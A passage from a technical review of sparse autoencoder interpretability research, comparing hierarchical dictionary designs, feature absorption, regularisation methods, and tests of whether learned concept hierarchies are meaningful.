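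The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents and between 32 and 80 active latents per token. With 80 active latents, a four-layer Tree SAE matched or beat both a TopK SAE and a four-layer Matryoshka SAE on splitting, absorption, preserving the language model's predictions, and the share of false parent-child pairs. Across all settings, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their advantage over Matryoshka SAEs was largest in small dictionaries and mostly disappeared at 49,000 latents.

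The tree is shallower in practice than in design. In the two-layer version with 80 active latents, the second layer holds three quarters of the dictionary but supplies only 11 of the 80. *Tree SAE* reports that siblings are active together less than 3% of the time and takes this as a sign that they represent different cases. This is encouraging because nothing in the design makes siblings exclusive, but rare latents seldom fire together anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that Tree SAEs still have more dead latents than other designs.

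### False parents

To find hierarchies in an SAE without a built-in tree, researchers usually look for a latent that is active whenever another is. They treat latent p as a parent of latent c if

P(p active | c active) > threshold

With a threshold near 1, this criterion is the definition of implication applied to latents instead of features. *Tree SAE* shows that the criterion often links latents with unrelated meanings.

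One of its examples is a latent for time that fires mainly on words like "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Three other latents fired only when it did. Two of them covered special cases of time words. The third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent also fired weakly. Because the rule counts any activation above zero, it treated the political latent as a special case of the time latent.

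Very common latents cause similar mistakes. One had no apparent meaning but fired on a fifth of all tokens, and most of the interpretable latents fired only when it did. Both examples come from Tree SAEs, but the researchers also found false parents in Matryoshka SAEs. Gating may create some false parents. If training places a politics latent under the time latent, the SAE can use the politics latent only if training also makes the time latent fire on political words.

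The researchers therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and call its direction v. The pair's score is

min(v·d_child, v·d_parent)

so both latents have to contribute to the child's concept. If v is the direction of a labrador's activation vector, (w_dog + w_lab)/√2, then latents along w_dog and w_lab both score 0.71. The time latent had a much lower score with the politics probe than with the probes for the other two children.

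Direction alone isn't enough either. The probe for a "Monday" latent was closer to a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. Absorption is another reason to keep both conditions. An absorbed labrador latent along (w_dog + w_lab)/√2 would meet the direction condition with its parent, the dog latent, but the pair would fail the activity condition because the dog latent does not fire on labradors.

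The second condition may also reject some real parents. The probe has to separate labradors from other dogs, so it could point mostly along w_lab and hardly at all along w_dog. To compare designs, the researchers counted a pair as hierarchical if both decoder vectors were among the five closest to the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. This is a fair test of the relation they defined, but their loss also encourages this alignment. Some links in their trees still fail the condition.

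### Reducing absorption without a tree

Some methods reduce absorption without giving the dictionary a hierarchy. One is C²R, Jin and colleagues' penalty on similar latents, which they apply to each latent and its nearest neighbour. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) instead change the training text, replacing 30% of its tokens with "…" before the language model reads it, to break up words that often occur together.

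Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 100 active latents per token, and repeated each run five times. They scored reconstruction by how closely the language model's predictions matched the originals when it ran on reconstructed activations, with 1 as a perfect match:

| | Absorption rate | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
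| Batch TopK with a penalty on overlap alone | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction. Most of that reduction may come from keeping decoder vectors apart, since penalizing only their similarity did nearly as well and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. An absorbed labrador latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog latent, so both penalties discourage it.

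The benefit varies by language model. In Llama-3-8B, C²R reduced the absorption rate from 0.147 to 0.041, while in Qwen3-8B the ordinary SAE's rate was already only 0.007. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption in Gemma fell to 0.026, but the reconstruction score dropped to 0.944.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues added masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, so they started from low rates. Their absorption scores for Gemma-2-2B, converted so that lower is better, changed as follows:

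| Active latents per token | Absorption without masking | Absorption with masking | Variance explained, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 53.5%, 53.1% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 59.0%, 59.4% |
| 80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 64.5%, 64.8% |
| 160 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 69.9%, 71.1% |

Masking helped when few latents could be active but not when many could. On the smaller Pythia-160M, it reduced absorption at all four levels, by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Narayanaswamy and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

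It is also unclear why masking should work. In the theory, absorption is rewarded because the specific feature implies the general one. Masking makes a word's context less predictable, but it does not change that implication, since "short" still starts with S and every labrador is still a dog. Masking may instead help by making the strength of the general feature vary more between occurrences, which limits how much of it a specific latent can represent exactly.

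### Assumptions and costs

| Method | What it assumes about the data | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | General features are the most useful when few latents are available | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| MP-SAE | Each new feature is perpendicular to the last one chosen | Lower in a toy tree, higher in GPT-2 | Best |
| H-SAE | Two levels, with one active child per parent | Lower | Better, with up to twice as many active latents |
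| Tree SAE | Each feature has at most one parent | About as low as Matryoshka | Better than TopK |
| C²R | Different features have different directions | Lower | Unchanged |
| Masking | Words that occur together cause absorption | Lower when few latents are active | Almost unchanged |

The ratings come from different models, layers and numbers of active latents, so they are better evidence of each effect's direction than of its size. Designs without a tree also reduce absorption. C²R assumes no tree, and a Matryoshka SAE orders its latents without linking any child to a parent. The success of tree-structured designs is therefore weaker evidence that the language model's features form a tree. These results show that the objective causes much of the absorption, whatever the shape of the underlying features. A dictionary that reduces absorption may still not recover a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders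 Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that most of the dictionaries it compared on an image model rarely get beyond two levels.

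## Tests of whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

A dictionary can avoid absorption and still link latents that are barely related. Designers of hierarchical dictionaries have mostly shown selected examples and scored their designs with their own metrics. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues apply the same metrics to six kinds of SAE, all trained on image encodings.

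### Requirements and scores

Grandien and colleagues require each latent to be interpretable, and then set six conditions for the links between latents:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child responds to more similar images |
| Siblings are similar | Average cosine similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is on |
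| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of inputs with both on where this holds |
| An active parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's active inputs with at least one child on |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on inputs with a child on |

For the first score, they compare the embeddings of every pair of images, the vectors e that the image model computes for them. They weight each pair by the latent's activations a on the two images, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

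specificity = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

A labrador latent should score higher than a dog latent, because labradors look more alike than dogs in general. But a noisy latent that responds to unrelated images also scores low, so a low score can reflect incoherence rather than generality. The parent was less specific than the child in 94% of links in the hand-built taxonomy of the ImageNet photo collection.

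Suppose a dictionary has these activations on six images:

| Image | Dog | Labrador | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last score in the list uses images 1 to 5, where a breed latent is on. Across these images, the dog latent falls from 1.0 to 0 while the strongest breed latent rises from 0.4 to 1.2. The two rankings are exactly opposite, so the rank correlation is −1. The dog latent is on for three of the four labradors, which gives an implication score of 0.75. It is stronger than the breed latent on two of those three.

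The relation is broader than "is a kind of", since Grandien and colleagues also count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis". The list also doesn't require siblings to be mutually exclusive.

### Links from activations

Of the six SAEs, only the H-SAE has explicit links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues borrowed a rule from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a system that explains image models through SAE latents. Latent p becomes a parent of latent c if p is on for a large enough share of c's total activation. Grandien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9.

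In the example, the dog latent is on for 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.0 of the labrador latent's total of 3.2. That share is 0.63, so the rule does not link them. It does link "dog" to "poodle", whose share is 1. The researchers then removed very rare latents, latents with too many children and small isolated groups. They also dropped any direct link that duplicated a longer path, such as one from "animal" to "labrador" when "dog" lies between them.

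The rule leaves out the pairs that absorption has damaged most. The pairs it keeps score well on implication almost by construction, so a dictionary with heavy absorption may produce a small graph with respectable scores. In language models, *Tree SAE* found that a similar rule often links latents with unrelated meanings.

### Six dictionaries on images

Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on three models: CLIP, which matches images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, of which they kept the 64 strongest on each input. They used separate sets of images to train the SAEs, build the graphs and score the graphs.

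Two of the six were Matryoshka SAEs. One has nested dictionary sizes, like the design of Bussmann and colleagues. The other has nested sparsity: it must reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. The EWG-SAE divides its latents into fixed groups with different sparsity weights. These are the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

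| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Links | Maximum depth | Latents at level three or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Plain TopK training already groups related concepts. About a third of its latents were in the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. The activations fitted the hierarchy less well, because parents were often active when none of their children were, and their activation strengths were only weakly related to their children's. The EWG-SAE did no better than plain TopK.

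Only the H-SAE's graph is a tree. Latents below the top level have an average of 1.5 parents in the TopK graph and about two in the nested-sparsity graph.

The nested-sparsity graph is also shallower than it looks. Specificity rises clearly from the first level to the second but hardly changes below that. About 1,700 of its latents, roughly half, had a sibling with which they shared more than half of their combined active inputs, whereas strictly exclusive siblings would share none. Two near-copies of one latent can be mistaken for parent and child if one fires slightly more widely than the other, and such a pair would score well on implication and similarity.

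The H-SAE's activations followed the hierarchy by design, but the meanings of its latents did not. Parent latents were nearly always more specific than their children, the reverse of what a hierarchy requires. One parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme, and one child had no recognisable theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute this more to the quality of the child latents than to the hierarchical structure.

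Muchane and colleagues had found sensible families with the same design on text. Their version had far more training data than the CLIP version, which used a few million images at most, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The MP-SAE, which Costa and colleagues presented as a move "from flat to hierarchical", produced an empty graph on CLIP. It picks each latent to explain what the earlier ones left over, so similar latents seldom fire together, and the rule for building the graph needs latents that do. When Grandien and colleagues switched to a rule based on how similar two latents' activations are, they obtained a graph of about 500 latents. Parents in this graph were active on only 12% of the inputs that activated their children, and they were the more general latent in only 3% of links. Both rules rely on joint activation, so neither graph shows whether the MP-SAE arranges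 concepts hierarchically in some other way, such as through its decoder directions.

The trends were similar for all three image models, which suggests that the way researchers train the SAEs matters more than the encodings.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent's latent turns off. Grandien and colleagues also describe a *soft* form, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. In the invented table, image 5 shows the ordinary form and images 1 to 4 show the soft one. The average correlation between parents and children was positive for every SAE with a graph, but each SAE had many parents with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate the soft form.

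Soft absorption follows from the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in toy dictionaries. With δ as the degree of absorption, the dog latent's activation is f_dog − δf_lab. Suppose the strengths of the two features vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ. As long as the dog latent stays on, its correlation with the labrador latent is

(ρ − δ) / √(1 − 2ρδ + δ²)

The correlation is negative whenever δ is larger than ρ. With ρ = 0.5, it falls from 0.5 without absorption to −0.31 when δ is 0.78, as it was in one of the toy experiments. A weak positive correlation is poor evidence of absorption, because the strengths may be only weakly related in the network itself. A negative correlation is stronger evidence, because we would not expect an image to look less like a dog as it looks more like a labrador.

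The requirement that a parent be at least as strong as its child is harder to defend for individual inputs. Grandien and colleagues give the example that a model may be highly confident that an egg is present but less confident that a chicken laid it. They expect the requirement to hold only on average.

### Birds and pools

Two of their examples come from the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP. In one, a "birds" latent has various kinds of bird below it, and "chicken" divides further into roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appear among the birds, probably because of their wings. In the other, "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as children, and billiards has two children of its own.

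Swimming pools and billiard tables look very different, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for both. The SAE may therefore have recovered a grouping that exists in CLIP, even though it makes little sense as a category to people. The automatic scores are unlikely to flag it, because they measure image similarity with CLIP's own embeddings. They mostly test whether a hierarchy is faithful to the model, not whether it is sensible to a person.

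Other groups made sense in neither way. A latent that fired mainly on birds against open sky had latents for moons and plants among its children, apparently because these often occur together. This is a particular risk with CLIP and DINOv2, where the SAEs received one vector per image, so the features for a cow and the field it stands in are active on the same input.

### Human and automated judges

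Wittenmayer and colleagues reduced that risk by training a Matryoshka SAE on small patches of each image. They used a lower threshold of 0.75, chosen by inspecting the resulting hierarchies. Up to five people then rated each of 990 linked pairs of latents and 110 random pairs on a five-point scale, and most linked pairs were rated "mostly" or "fully" related. The researchers excluded anyone who had rated a random pair above 3, so the remaining ratings of random pairs are low by design and make a poor baseline. Two latents can also be related without one being the parent of the other.

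They tested direction separately by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge 1,000 linked pairs of latents. It found a consistent concept in both latents for 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its parent and child labels matched the direction in the graph for 300 of the 376 (80%), compared with 50% expected from guessing. It therefore confirmed the direction of only 30% of all the links sampled. The judge also accepted parts as children, such as "tail" under "dog", which a strict taxonomy would exclude.

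### Tests on language models

The closest tests on text come from developers of new dictionaries. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs of increasing size together and assigned most latents a parent in the next smaller SAE. Their loss encourages a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's. For comparison, they trained four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by similarity. They then measured how often a parent was on when its child was:

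| Activations | Trained together | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Training the SAEs together helped in every case, but the average still falls well short of strict implication, and on Qwen3-4B most children fired without their parents. Absorption between parent and child does not obviously explain this, because the two latents belong to separate SAEs. Each SAE has to reconstruct the input alone, so turning the parent off when the child fires would have no benefit. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method is at fault or some activations are not hierarchical.

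A language model also judged 5,000 pairs of latents from their top examples, and it identified a hierarchical relation more often in the SAEs trained together. But it only had to judge whether *either* latent was a special case of the other, so a link pointing the wrong way would still pass.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, compared several designs on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, including their own, which allows a latent up to three parents. They sampled 800 single-parent links from each design and ran three tests on new text. The parent had to predict the child's contribution better than rival candidates did, and the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what the parent achieved. A language model that did not know which method produced the link also had to accept the child as a more specific version of the parent.

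| Dictionary | Absorption score | Parent predicts child | Child adds information | Judge accepts link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 51% | 72% | 76% | 69% |
| Matryoshka, one parent per child | 13% | 48% | 55% | 24% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10% | 93% | 92% | 57% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Shen and colleagues | 9% | 100% | 97% | 77% |

Absorption is a poor guide to link quality. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but the worst links, while ordinary SAEs had by far the most absorption, yet the judge rated their links second best.

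The first two tests closely resemble the criteria Shen and colleagues use to choose their links, so their near-perfect scores are unsurprising. The judge is more independent, but a method can also score well with it by proposing only its safest links. Shen and colleagues' method gives a parent to 23% of latents, whereas their version of Luo and colleagues' method gives one to 80% of the latents outside the top level. If the samples are representative, the judge would accept about 13,000 links from the second method and about 5,400 from the first, including links to latents with several parents.

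About 24% of the latents that have a parent in Shen and colleagues' graph have more than one. In their main example, a latent for "appellant" in reports of lawsuits has three parents, which respond to phrases about appeals, to forms of the word "appeal" and to the parties in a case. All three parents were on for 442 of the child's 484 activations. The judge's instructions for such links allow a child to combine its parents' meanings. The "appellant" latent may be such a combination, since it fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were on. If so, it is more like the latent for "blue square" than the one for "labrador", which adds something that "dog" and "animal" together do not imply.
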